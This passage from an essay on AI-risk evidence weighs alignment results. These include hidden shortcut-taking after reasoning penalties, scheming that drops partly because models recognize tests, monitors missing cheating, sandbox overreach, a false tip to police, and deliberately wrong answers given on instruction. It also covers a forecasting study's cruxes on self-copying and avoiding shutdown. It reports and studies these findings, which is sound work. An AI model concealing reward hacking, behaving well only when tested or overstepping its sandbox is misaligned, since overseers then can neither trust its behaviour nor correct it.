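If developers train a model against whatever their tests detect, a lower rate may mean that the behavior is gone or only that the tests no longer detect it. For example, after the accidental penalty that Dragan and Popa describe, the model discussed fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled. The measured improvement in such cases is likely whether or not the model has become safer, so it is little evidence of safety. Google uses this example to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

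*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) summarizes an experiment with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches models to reason about written safety rules before they act. The method greatly reduced the measured rate of scheming, but some covert actions remained. Part of the reduction came from models recognizing the tests, so the method helped, but by less than the measured reduction suggests.

Detection is imperfect even without such training. UK AISI calls its figures for cheating lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some attempts. Monitoring may also be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let one AI system catch another misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they expected.

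### What would change people's minds

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. Half were skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and half were experts worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100.

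The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics generally weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments with many steps, but would respond to real demonstrations of danger. Their most important cruxes included demonstrations of harmful power-seeking and the development of lethal technologies. The worried group's most important cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research.

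One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI systems had developed abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. But the Institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

The evidence may be more useful than that suggests. Suppose both groups saw a demonstration that was ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that wasn't. Bayes' rule would raise the skeptics' probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to about 1.2% and the worried group's from 20% to about 71%. The gap in percentage points would grow, even though the skeptics' estimate would be about ten times as high as before.

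The incidents of 2026 have probably not settled the skeptics' question about power-seeking, because none clearly involved an attempt to gain lasting influence. Tests of current models also can't resolve the disagreement about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

### Which results should move which premise

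The probability of Alignment Difficulty should change most with evidence about how hard it is to remove misaligned behavior from the situations a model will meet in use. The fall in sandbox overreach between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is a reason to lower it, but only modestly until someone shows that the improvement doesn't depend on the model recognizing the test. Peralice's experiment is a reason to raise it a little, because it suggests that training improves behavior most where the model can see a trap. Monitoring ordinary use comes closest to Carlsmith's standard, if the monitor catches most of what happens.

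The probability of High-Impact Failures already assumes Alignment Difficulty, so another demonstration that a model will break rules shouldn't raise it much. Counting the same result fully toward both premises would exaggerate its effect. The probability of High-Impact Failures depends on how much damage failures do, whether they happen across many copies at once, and how quickly people notice and respond. After the hacking exercise, UK AISI stopped giving models internet access as standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic. This is a small example of the correction Carlsmith hoped early incidents would bring, and a slight reason to lower the probability. Weaker monitoring is a reason to raise it, because people can't correct failures they don't see.

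Some results should not change the probability of either premise, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police or the tiny difference between the sandbox rates of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Summerfield and colleagues describe another, from a study in which models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to. This result mainly shows that models follow instructions.
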